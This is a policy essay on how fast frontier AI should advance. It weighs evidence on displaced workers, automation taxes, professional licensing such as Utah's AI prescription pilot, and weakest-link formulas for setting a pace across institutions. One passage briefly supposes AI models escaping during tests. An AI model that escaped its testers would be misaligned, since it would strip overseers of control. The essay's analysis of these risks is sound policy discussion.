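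In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) compared 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that roughly form a local labor market. They measured each zone's exposure by the growth of Chinese imports in each industry, weighted by the industry's share of local jobs. A zone full of furniture factories was much more exposed than one full of hospitals. Imports can also grow because Americans want to buy more, so to isolate the effect of China's growing capacity to export, they predicted each zone's exposure from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries.

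The shock stopped intensifying around 2010, but the exposed regions had still not recovered by 2019. Import competition had by then reduced the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, which was 55% of the total decline since the start of the century. Other employers offset little of this loss, so about 86% of it showed up as a fall in the overall employment rate.

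Few people moved away. Autor and colleagues found a net loss of population only among immigrants and among native-born adults aged 25 to 39. Government payments rose, mostly through Social Security and Medicare rather than programmes that help people find work, but they replaced little of the lost income. Employment rates in coal regions were also still depressed more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980.

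These estimates compare more exposed regions with less exposed ones, so they do not by themselves give the effect on the whole country. Consumers everywhere gained from cheaper goods, and standard trade models suggest that the United States as a whole gained slightly. The losses were severe because they were concentrated and long-lasting.

*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a later study, followed individual workers as well as regions, using employment records from 43 states for 2000 to 2019. After 2010, exposed regions regained more jobs than they had lost, although employment remained low relative to the population. The new jobs went mainly to young adults who had been below working age when the shock began, and to immigrants taking their first American job. Many were relatively low-paid jobs in health care, education, shops and restaurants. On average, the original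 manufacturing workers never fully recovered their earnings, and they were less likely than similar workers elsewhere to find work in another region.

The lag therefore depends on whether one measures the number of jobs or the earnings of displaced workers. The exposed regions took more than a decade to replace the number of jobs they lost. Many of the displaced workers will retire before their earnings recover, so a rule that delayed AI until these workers had recovered their earnings or retired would delay it for a generation.

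### A temporary tax on automation

If displaced workers adjust slowly, a government might want to slow the shock, and Lehr and Restrepo (2024) calculate by how much in *Optimal Gradualism*. In their model, a new technology can do certain jobs more and more cheaply, and the people in those jobs move to others at a limited rate. Everyone eventually earns more, but wages fall for workers who have not yet moved.

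In the model, workers in a disrupted job earn exactly what it would cost, including tax, to have the technology do the same work, so a 10% tax on the technology makes their wages 10% higher than they would be without the tax.

The best tax rate depends on three quantities, which the formula multiplies together:

- the total wages of workers still in disrupted jobs, relative to spending on the technology
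- how much more an extra dollar is worth to those workers than to the average person
- the percentage by which their wages fall when use of the technology rises by 1%.

Suppose the wages of workers in the disrupted jobs total three times the spending on the technology, an extra dollar is worth 10% more to these workers than to the average person, and 1% more use of the technology lowers their wages by 0.2%. The tax would be 3 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 6%. The full formula adds a similar term for everyone else, whose wages the technology raises. As workers leave the disrupted jobs, the tax helps fewer people, so the best rate eventually falls to zero.

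Lehr and Restrepo apply this to American routine jobs, such as data entry and welding. People who held such jobs in 1985 had lost 16% in wages by 2007 relative to similar workers. The model matches this loss if workers leave routine jobs at only 2.7% a year, a rate at which half would still be there after 26 years. The best tax on automation in the model is then 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995. It then falls gradually, reaching 1% by 2020 in the version with the quickest phase-out. Without the tax, automation makes the disrupted workers 1% to 3% worse off over their lifetimes, while with it they gain up to 1%.

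The tax works less well for Chinese imports. Each year, 1.8% of the affected workers leave their jobs, and their lifetime loss is 9.5% to 12%. A tax of 5% to 10% during the 1990s, then phased out, would reduce the loss only to a little under 9%.

Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slower invention in either case, even if the government does not tax the technology. This weakens the argument for slowing AI development to protect workers. A small tax on automation costs the economy little, because firms first give up the uses that were barely worthwhile, and the government can return the revenue to the public. Slower invention makes every use of the technology more expensive and raises no revenue. Once the best tax is in place, faster invention always helps in the model, because the government can raise the tax if it wants firms to adopt the technology more slowly.

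The theory does not establish whether slower invention would help when there is no tax. Faster progress is more likely to be good if workers change jobs quickly, their incomes don't fall far behind other people's, and the technology starts slowly. AI could fail to meet all three conditions, so the result for routine jobs may not apply to it.

### When displaced workers cannot borrow

Lehr and Restrepo's tax takes from people who gain from automation to help those who lose. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that slowing automation can make the economy more efficient, so even a government that does not care about inequality could have a reason to slow it.

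A displaced worker who expects to earn a decent wage again in five years would like to borrow against that income to pay the rent now, but banks seldom make such loans. An extra dollar today is therefore worth much more to the worker than a dollar in five years. The firm that automated the job weighs present and future profits at the market interest rate and ignores that it is cutting wages when workers most need the money. Slowing automation shifts some of the workers' income into the years before their wages recover.

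Beraja and Zorzi calibrate their model to American wages since 1980. Without intervention, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best policy extends this to 22 years with a tax that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and fades to roughly zero by year 25.

The overall benefit is equivalent to raising consumption permanently by 0.20%, or about $100 a year for someone who spends $50,000. Displaced workers gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and future generations lose 0.08%. An earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), estimated the overall gain at about 4%, twenty times as much. Slowing automation is beneficial in both versions, but the size of the benefit evidently depends heavily on how one builds the model.

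### Do these results apply to AI?

Both papers study automation that spread over decades. AI companies now release several significantly better models in the time it takes to complete a degree, while workers probably change occupations no faster than before. That should strengthen the case for spreading out the disruption. Lehr and Restrepo's study of Colombia also supports gradual change. Colombia cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years from 1990, which would have been the best pace only if workers could leave the affected industries at about 20% a year. The actual rate was about 3%. Still, we can't calculate the right tax on AI from a model of data-entry clerks in 1985.

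Both models also assume that displaced workers can move to better jobs. A clerk who loses a job to office software can retrain as a bookkeeper, and extra time to retrain is valuable because bookkeeping still pays. But if AI takes over bookkeeping three years later, the clerk has spent time and money training for another disappearing occupation. Slowing AI to give people time to retrain would then help less, though it would still keep them in work for longer.

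Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation could affect the economy, models only two extremes, in which displaced workers either move smoothly to tasks that AI cannot yet do or leave the labor force permanently. This keeps the model manageable but omits the intermediate case, in which workers adjust slowly. A forecast of output from such a model is therefore of little use in determining the best pace for workers.

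Finally, the tax in both papers applies to the use of a technology, so it slows adoption. Companies could keep inventing better AI while employers paid the tax. The tax might slow development a little by reducing AI companies' revenue, but the estimated benefits do not depend on that.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

The clearest warning signs concern people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 study by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, examined payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for millions of American workers. It found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

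The comparison accounted for changes affecting whole firms, so a general downturn at technology companies cannot easily explain the result. But interest rates had risen and many companies had overhired during the pandemic. Firms that want to shrink often begin by hiring fewer graduates, whether or not they use AI.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much smaller effects over the same period. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records. Chatbots had spread widely but had no detectable effect on pay or hours, and the data ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two. Both studies could be right, since a company can hire fewer graduates without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff.

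Both studies also cover a period when AI could complete very little paid work on its own. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in areas such as design, video and data analysis, at least as well as a human professional. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two slightly older models.

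This does not mean that AI could replace 41% of freelancers, because somebody still has to work out which results are good enough to use, and most jobs involve more than completing projects from a written brief. But success on the index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Over the same period, at Lehr and Restrepo's rate, fewer than 3% of the workers in a disrupted occupation would have left it. Employment studies appear months or years after the period they cover, so they could miss such a change until it was well under way.

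Losing junior jobs could also cause harm that a slower pace would only postpone. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, consider careers in which people must do junior work before senior work. Automating the junior tasks lowers pay early in these careers and raises it later. Since most people value income now more than income in twenty years, fewer people start these careers, and the economy eventually runs short of experienced workers. If the technology saves firms only a little money, total output falls in the long run.

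Asriyan and colleagues test the idea on industrial robots. American industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks lost more jobs than others, their workforces grew older, and the pay gap between young and old workers widened. Asriyan and colleagues calculate that robots still raised total output, because the cost savings were large enough. AI may save much more than robots did, but it may also replace a larger share of junior work, such as drafting contracts or fixing simple bugs.

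The losses in this model fall mostly on later generations, while those in Beraja and Zorzi's model fall on workers during the transition. Extra time would help a displaced welder retrain, but it would not give a future lawyer a reason to spend years in a badly paid junior job. That would take something like subsidised training. Asriyan and colleagues warn that any policy to prevent the fall in output would make somebody worse off, since today's senior workers benefit from being scarce.

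### Can income support replace delay?

An alternative to slowing AI is to let it advance and compensate the people who lose. If AI makes a country much richer, taxing some of the gains to pay displaced workers should leave them no worse off, while everyone else gets the benefits sooner. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a government that could direct payments precisely to workers in disrupted jobs would have no reason to tax the technology itself.

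Some forms of support have worked well. Wage insurance encourages people to return to work by paying part of the difference when a new job pays less than their old one. AI Frontiers reports that an American wage insurance scheme raised participants' chances of employment by an estimated 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on other benefits. AI Frontiers also praises Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, which subsidises workers on reduced hours and helped to keep unemployment from rising in the 2008 financial crisis. But it is designed to preserve jobs until demand returns, so it is less useful when AI has taken over a job permanently.

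It is hard to identify which workers to compensate. The US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme offered retraining, longer unemployment benefits and wage insurance to workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for every dollar of labor income lost to Chinese imports, payments under the programme rose by less than one cent. Officials had to decide whether imports had caused each group of layoffs, and deciding whether AI caused a layoff would probably be harder. A universal payment avoids this problem but costs far more, because most of it goes to people who have lost nothing.

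The size and timing of payments matter too. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that the government would have to give the average displaced worker about $20,000 in wage supplements to match the benefit of the automation tax in their model. For 10 million workers, that would be $200 billion, less than a tenth of the CARES Act. In the 2022 version of their paper, a single payment of $10,000 did less good than slowing automation, partly because it did little for workers who were still short of cash years later. Combining payments with slower automation produced large gains.

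The United States could afford such payments, but Congress would have to approve them and keep renewing them. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance stop accepting new workers in July 2022. AI Frontiers notes that a universal basic income would need permanent political support. It also reports a proposal to give people shares in the economy instead, so that they would not depend on each new budget. But Autor and Neil Thompson, the economists who proposed this, expect it to take decades to spread ownership widely.

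An emergency could make Congress act faster, as it did in March 2020, but labor-market damage may never look like an emergency. Autor, Dorn and Hanson published their first major paper on the China shock in 2013, three years after the shock had peaked. With a similar delay for AI, the evidence for a support programme would arrive several generations of models too late.

Money also does not restore a career. Autor and colleagues link the loss of manufacturing jobs to lower marriage rates, more children in poverty, and more deaths from drugs and alcohol, particularly among young men. More generous payments might have prevented some of this, but the payments to exposed regions were too small to test that. Delay is also an incomplete remedy, since ten more years would let a 55-year-old translator reach retirement, but a 30-year-old would still need another occupation.

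A tax on automation would also need a statute, and legislators would have to define automation to cover software subscriptions as well as robots. A government that cannot pass income support may therefore be unable to pass the tax either. If a good support programme were already in place, displaced workers would be a much weaker reason to slow AI. A legislature that has not yet created such a programme would therefore often be the institution holding back the pace, even though workers suffer from the delay.

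## Does professional licensing need a slower frontier or already slow AI's use?

Companies are usually free to use AI if a legislature does nothing about it. But under professional licensing, software usually can't do a doctor's or lawyer's job on its own, however capable it is, unless the state changes its rules. Slow licensing therefore normally makes people wait for AI's benefits, whereas slow lawmaking or testing exposes them to harm from it.

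To get a licence, people typically have to complete approved training and pass an exam. The licence also makes them answerable for their work, since a state board can suspend a doctor who prescribes carelessly. In 2025, 21.6% of employed Americans, about 35 million people, held a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The share was 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technicians and 59.8% in legal occupations, which include paralegals, but only 6.4% in computer and mathematical occupations and 8.9% in office and administrative support. Licensing may therefore slow AI's use in hospitals and law firms, but it can do little to slow it in programming or clerical work.

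Licensed professionals can also use AI. An American Medical Association survey found that 66% of doctors used some form of it in their work in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. Licensing mainly prevents the use of AI without a doctor involved.

The FDA, by contrast, approves medical devices as products. City Journal reports that the number of AI systems with FDA approval rose from roughly 40 to more than 1,200 in ten years. Most of them help doctors read scans, so a licensed person still decides what to do. Approving products can take more work for each new generation of AI than licensing people does. A doctor can use a new model under an existing licence, but a company that substantially changes an approved device may need another review, unless the FDA agreed to the change in advance.

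### The "normal technology" argument

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate steps, and each can only go so fast. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. For example, systems that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime still mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods.

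One of their examples is a tool from the medical-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that somebody else had spotted the problem. Hospitals have good reason to test such tools slowly, even without licensing rules.

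The argument applies better to treatment decisions than to paperwork, which doctors have been quick to hand to AI. It also doesn't isolate the effect of licences, because fear of lawsuits and the difficulty of changing hospital routines slow adoption too.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their view. In a May 2026 newsletter essay, they stressed that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, since an attacker can cause harm without reorganising a company first. In July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Amodei argues for pacing because he believes recursive self-improvement has already begun, so this exception may matter soon.

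In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. They accepted that slowing change can provide valuable time, but criticised people who treat existing professions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. One of their examples was a ban on legal advice from AI.

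If licensed professions adopt AI slowly, they already have some of the time that a pacing rule would give them. A slower frontier would add little to that time, though it could still reduce the danger from attackers and from models that escape during tests.

### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company kept to a contract on safety and privacy. Utah did not license the software or pass a new statute for it. Federal law was another obstacle, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene.

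Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which arranged the agreement, opened in May 2024, about 20 months before the state began trying out an AI prescriber. The system's task is narrow. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that it can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only if a licensed provider has already prescribed it.

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors who reviewed those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In about 6% of all cases, the AI recommended renewal and the doctor disagreed. Some of those doctors may have been too cautious, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in good results. The state has begun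 an independent review.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* describes a plan for doctors to check the AI's output for the first 250 patients. That is enough to find common mistakes but not rare ones. Even if none of the 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence), or about 12,000 patients in a million renewals.

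Utah moved quickly on its AI prescription pilot partly by bypassing the people who normally decide. The clinicians in charge of medical licensing said the pilot blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). By July the state's medical board wanted it halted, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*.

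One dispute is whether the AI should have to see a patient's existing health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of access against the information clinicians ordinarily have when renewing a prescription. That seems the right comparison, since human prescribers sometimes work without full records too. But an unsure doctor can phone the patient's usual clinic, and a board could reasonably want to know what the AI does instead.

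If the pilot goes badly, it will be because Utah relaxed its rules too early. A slower frontier would not have prevented that, since the state could have made the same agreement for an older, less capable model.

### Two attempts to open up legal services

Lawyers have similar protection. In Utah, with some exceptions, only licensed Bar members may advise others on how the law applies to their circumstances, and breaking this rule can be a crime. Most states also stop nonlawyers from investing in law firms.

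These rules can hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that more than 70% of defendants in American debt-collection lawsuits lose because they never respond, even though many of the suits have no merit. In New York, a nonprofit called Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in the response form. A federal judge shielded it from the rules on unauthorised practice, but an appeals court overturned that decision. An AI system could probably explain the form just as well but would face the same legal uncertainty.

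In 2020, Arizona ended its ban on nonlawyer ownership, and Utah's Supreme Court created a "sandbox" in which approved businesses could offer services that its rules would otherwise forbid. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports that by January 2024 the court had received 105 applications and the number of authorised businesses had reached 51. Together they had provided 76,216 services.

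Curl and colleagues count only 20 complaints to the office that ran the sandbox. Lawyers and commerce groups still petitioned both states' supreme courts to limit the reforms. Arizona's court refused, and the number of authorised businesses there grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah's court raised its eligibility requirements, and the number in Utah fell from 39 to 11 over the same period.

The low number of complaints is encouraging but weak evidence of safety, because clients may not notice bad legal advice. A working group's draft report in the papers for the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) also says that the sandbox's data were limited and that nobody collects comparable figures for ordinary lawyers.

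The draft also concludes that the sandbox came too early for AI. The sandbox approved only one service with little or no lawyer involvement, and that service never launched. Capable AI arrived about five years later and became available to the public without anyone seeking Utah's permission. The working group now wants to exempt legal software from the practice rules if it clearly warns users that it is not a lawyer, that it can make mistakes and that their conversations are not privileged.

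Other states have made different choices. Colorado has a three-year policy of not prosecuting providers that meet certain safeguards, while New York is considering a ban on legal advice from chatbots. Texas exempts software that carries a clear disclaimer. The draft calls the Texas law recent, but legislators passed it in 1999, about five months after a federal judge banned a program called Quicken Family Lawyer. Licensing rules can evidently change quickly when many people want a product and the legislature is willing to overrule the profession.

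Faster licensing reform could add to the load on courts by making legal help cheaper. Curl and colleagues cite a rough prediction that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. If both sides in a dispute use AI to write more and longer documents, their costs may not fall, and judges will have more to read.

### Asking a chatbot instead

Licensing delays AI only if people can't easily get the same service elsewhere. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people asked ChatGPT about health every day. About seven in ten of these conversations in the United States took place outside normal clinic hours. OpenAI had reason to publicise a large number because it was about to launch a health product, but even if the true number were half that, people would be getting a lot of medical advice from an unlicensed source.

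Since October 2025, OpenAI's rules have forbidden people to use its services for tailored medical or legal advice without involving a licensed professional. ChatGPT still answers such questions, and OpenAI's new health product lets users connect their medical records.

People can make bad decisions even when they consult a model that can answer well. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford tested this in a trial that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details,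 and the models often mixed good suggestions with bad ones.

The models in that trial are now more than two years old, and later ones give better answers. HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in May 2025, grades replies in 5,000 realistic health conversations against criteria written by doctors. GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial, scored 32%, while the newer o3 scored 60%. Better models may also prompt users for details they forget to mention, but a benchmark of written conversations can't show how real patients would act on the advice.

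Figures on legal questions are scarcer. The Utah working group says that people without lawyers regularly use ChatGPT and similar models for advice and to draft court filings, and that this would probably count as unauthorised practice. By spring 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 1,000 court decisions about AI-invented material such as fake cases. Many of the decisions involved people who represented themselves. His count leaves out everyone a chatbot helped and every error a judge missed, so it cannot give an error rate.

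Regulators have mostly tolerated this. The working group found few legal challenges, and prosecutions for unauthorised practice were already uncommon. The lawsuit over the woman with epilepsy, whose parents allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine, may test whether courts will apply licensing rules to a chatbot. For now, the rules restrain a small company that wants to sell an AI lawyer more than they restrain a general chatbot that also answers legal questions.

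The right comparison for such advice is also unclear. A chatbot may be worse than a good doctor but better than waiting until Monday to see one, or than ignoring a debt-collection lawsuit. Slowing the frontier would leave people asking today's models for advice for longer, which would increase the harm from bad advice if newer models answer more accurately. But it could reduce harm if people would trust newer models so much that they stopped seeing doctors they needed.

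### When could licensing limit the pace?

In most cases, licensing capacity does not limit how fast frontier AI can safely be developed. Overloaded boards delay useful services, and speeding them up would let AI into more clinics, but it would not make building a stronger model any safer. In these cases, extra licensing capacity would not justify faster development.

This remains true if licensing takes longer than the 30 months assumed in the worked example. Utah's working group produced its draft 45 months after ChatGPT's release, and the rule is still not final. If one in every ten generations of AI requires new rules, a 45-month lag works out to 4.5 months per generation, half of what the security agencies needed. Licensing would need as much time per generation as the agencies did only if one generation in five required new rules.

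Professional licensing could limit the pace of deployment if AI began to do licensed work outside the rules in ways that caused serious harm. An agent that obtains medicines for people is more dangerous than a chatbot that describes side effects, and a new generation of AI might gain such an ability before any licensing board had considered it. It would usually be sensible to block that use until somebody had tested it. Delaying the whole model would make sense only if its developer could not reliably block the use.

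Licensing could also fail while appearing to work, because a doctor's signature protects patients only if the doctor can still catch mistakes. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, experienced doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the decline. If each generation of AI made new kinds of mistakes that doctors took two years to learn to catch, licensing would need two years between generations. But hospitals could keep using an older model instead, which is another reason to restrict use before restricting development.

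Professions may also gain from delay, so it is hard to take their own view of whether they are ready at face value. The Utah working group cites research suggesting that reports of unauthorised legal practice come more often from lawyers than from consumers. Utah's medical board could still be right about the prescription pilot, even though its members' profession stands to lose work. The independent review should provide better evidence than the board's alarm or Doctronic's own doctors.

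## Should the pace follow the slowest institution or an average?

A pacing rule has to turn the readiness of several institutions into a single pace. Economists study a similar problem when many people contribute to a public good, something everyone can use without leaving less for others. AI safety may be such a good, according to Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They warn that companies may supply too little of it because they bear the costs while everybody shares the benefits. The protection people get also depends on how the separate efforts combine.

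### Flood walls and city walls

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of what people contributed. In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that it could also equal the smallest contribution or the largest. He illustrated the smallest-contribution case with a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each resident builds a flood wall along their own stretch of coast. Once the sea gets over the lowest wall, it floods the whole island, so a resident gains nothing by building higher than the least careful neighbor. Brooks retells the story in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*.

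The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses city walls to illustrate the three cases, which he calls total effort, weakest link and best shot. In the first, a wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, so a hard worker can make up for a lazy one. In the second, attackers can climb over at the lowest point, so only the smallest effort counts. In the third, the city has several walls, and perhaps only the highest matters. Varian notes that many real systems mix these cases.

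Security agencies do all three kinds of work. When several testing institutes divide up new models, their efforts add up. Discovering a danger is closer to a best shot, because once Britain's AISI finds that a model can break into company networks, it can tell every other government. Patching is closer to a weakest link, since an attacker may need only one unpatched computer to get into a network.

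People's incentives differ too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987) predicted that people would leave the work to others least often when the smallest contribution determined the result and most often when the largest did, and their experiments confirmed this. Governments may therefore be tempted to let Britain pay for discovering dangers, while each still has a strong reason to fix its own computers.

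### Can strong security agencies make up for a slow legislature?

Faster institutions can stand in for slower ones to some extent. In June 2026, the US government took only days to restrict new models, which Congress might not have done in years. But Fortune (2026) noted that the government had acted with few rules and little transparency, and a good statute would have provided more of both.

Other tasks are harder to transfer between institutions. A security agency cannot tax the gains from AI to support displaced workers, and a legislature cannot determine by voting whether a model can help someone design a virus. Spare testers at AISI would not shorten the queue for retraining in Levy Yeyati's model.

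Courts are a better substitute for legislatures, because negligence law already covers many harms that no statute mentions. How far one institution can replace another depends on how much their roles overlap, and the roles of labor markets and security agencies hardly overlap at all.

A simple sum makes no sense for the five institutions. If each could cope with one new generation of AI a year, the sum would be five a year, but every institution would have to deal with all five. The best-shot rule would set the pace by the fastest institution and overload the rest. That leaves the minimum, some kind of average, or something in between.

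### One formula for the whole range

Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, analyse a formula that covers all these cases. Applied to institutions, it is

G = (Σ wᵢ × gᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here gᵢ is the fastest pace institution i can cope with (in generations per month), wᵢ is its weight, and G is the permitted pace. If the weights add up to 1, G is a kind of average.

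The number ρ (rho) expresses how far one institution can substitute for another. At ρ = 1, G is the ordinary average, and extra capacity counts equally in any institution. As ρ falls, the slower institutions count for more, and as ρ approaches negative infinity, G approaches the pace of the slowest. Economists often convert ρ into an elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that an elasticity close to zero between technology and human labor means that neither can replace the other.

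The table applies the formula to the five invented figures from the worked example. The legislature needs 7.2 months per generation, courts 4.8, security agencies 9, labor markets 6 and professional licensing 3. Each institution has a weight of one fifth.

| ρ | What the rule does | Permitted interval (months) | Months of work the security agencies receive each month | Overloaded institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
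| Rises without limit | Follows the fastest | 3 | 3 | All except licensing |
| 1 | Averages speeds | 5.2 | 1.7 | Legislature, security agencies, labor markets |
| −1 | Averages intervals | 6 | 1.5 | Legislature, security agencies |
| −5 | Leans towards the slowest | about 7.1 | 1.3 | Security agencies and, barely, the legislature |
| Falls without limit | Follows the slowest | 9 | 1 | None |

Averaging speeds and averaging intervals give different answers, for the same reason that driving somewhere at 30 miles an hour and back at 60 gives an average speed of 40, not 45: the slow leg takes more time. Averaging the five institutions' speeds gives a lot of weight to licensing, which could cope with four generations a year. The intervals they need add up to 30 months, so the average interval is 6 months.

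The value of ρ also determines how much a small improvement in each institution raises the permitted pace. Licensing can cope with three times the pace that the security agencies can. At ρ = 1, adding a little capacity to either one raises the permitted pace equally. At ρ = −1, adding it to the security agencies raises the pace nine times as much as adding it to licensing, and at ρ = −5, 729 times as much.

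A pace set by any average in the table would still overload the security agencies. With a new generation every 6 months, they receive 1.5 months of work each month, while the licensing boards use only half their capacity. The five institutions use exactly 100% of their capacity on average, so an official who looked only at that figure would conclude that they were coping.

Lowering ρ further does not solve this problem. At ρ = −20, when institutions can hardly substitute for one another, the permitted interval is still only 8.3 months. An average of unequal numbers is always larger than the smallest, so the slowest institution falls behind under any rule except the weakest link.

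### Failures that do not cancel out

The case for following the slowest institution is that success in one place often does not prevent failure in another. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986 because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. Better computers or a better-trained crew would not have saved it. Economists call this reasoning the O-ring theory, after the seal, and Conversable Economist (2026) describes how Charles Jones of Stanford University applies it to AI.

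If an untested model helps someone start an epidemic, spare capacity in the courts does not make up for the failure to test it. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for the weakest safeguard.

Averaging speeds handles this especially badly. If the security agencies in the example closed down, their speed would be zero, but the average of the five speeds would fall only slightly, and the permitted interval would rise from 5.2 months to 5.9. A rule that lets AI advance almost as fast without any security agencies is not a useful measure of readiness.

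Following the slowest institution also requires less information than following an average. A regulator has to identify that institution and estimate its capacity, but does not have to decide how much court capacity is worth one unit of licensing capacity.

However, even on Anarchia, the lowest wall does not always determine everyone's protection. Brooks points out that residents can build a wall around their own land. Suppose two people split a square island down the middle. Each has a coastline equal to two sides of the square, and a wall along the boundary would add the length of one more side. Building that extra wall raises a resident's total cost by half, but it keeps their land dry even if the neighbor builds nothing.

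People can put similar barriers around parts of society. If a state keeps AI from prescribing medicines until its medical board is ready, a slow board need not endanger patients elsewhere. Such barriers work less well against hackers, who can attack a hospital from another country, and may hardly work at all against a new virus. The weakest-link rule is therefore most convincing for harms that spread well beyond the field where they begin.

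### The power to hold everyone back

Under the weakest-link rule, a minor body could halt the whole industry. If the worked example also included a technical standards committee that needs 24 months per generation, the permitted interval would rise from 9 months to 24. It would rise from 6 months to 9 if the pace followed the average of the intervals, and from 5.2 months to 6 if it followed the average of the speeds.

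If the pace strictly followed the slowest institution, the delay at the EU's standards committee would have held up AI itself, even though few voters have heard of the committee.

The permitted pace therefore depends on who draws up the list of relevant institutions, since adding a name can only slow it or leave it unchanged. Varian finds a similar effect when some people find effort more burdensome than others. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very burdensome, so a system that depends on its weakest link becomes less reliable as the group grows. If each institution has an independent 5% chance of being badly stuck in a given year, the chance that at least one is stuck is 23% with five institutions and 92% with fifty. Counting every state's medical board or every regional labor market separately could bring AI to a halt even if the country was coping as well as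 before.

Naval convoys had the same problem, because ships that have to stay together can sail no faster than the slowest one, so it matters which ships join. During the Second World War, the Allies sent slower merchant ships across the Atlantic in separate convoys, while fast liners such as the *Queen Mary* often sailed alone.

Measuring only the institutions on a list can also miss the weakest point, which may be a gap between them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that no single body has authority over all the areas that AI affects, and that organisations planning separately may leave critical gaps. One of Mengesha's examples is a cyberattack that disables a research laboratory's biological safety systems. The cyber agency and the laboratory's regulator could each be ready for its usual work while nobody had prepared for such an attack.

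Institutions would also gain power by being slow. A security agency that set the national pace of AI could ask for a larger budget in return for working faster, and a profession could ask for protection from competition. Poland's parliament had a similar problem until 1791, because any deputy could end a session and void everything it had passed. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any laws, and foreign powers could block reform by bribing a few deputies.

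Progress can stall even if nobody tries to obstruct it. In Cornes and Hartley's weakest-link model, people can settle on any common level of effort up to the lowest that anyone would choose for the whole group. Nobody wants to do more alone, because the extra effort would not change the group's result. Cornes and Hartley add that experiments have not supported the hope that people will settle on the best of these levels.

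In the worked example, the legislature could let its time per generation rise from 7.2 months to 9 without slowing AI, and so could the other institutions. Once all five needed 9 months, no single institution could raise the permitted pace by improving, and each would have an excuse to wait for the others.

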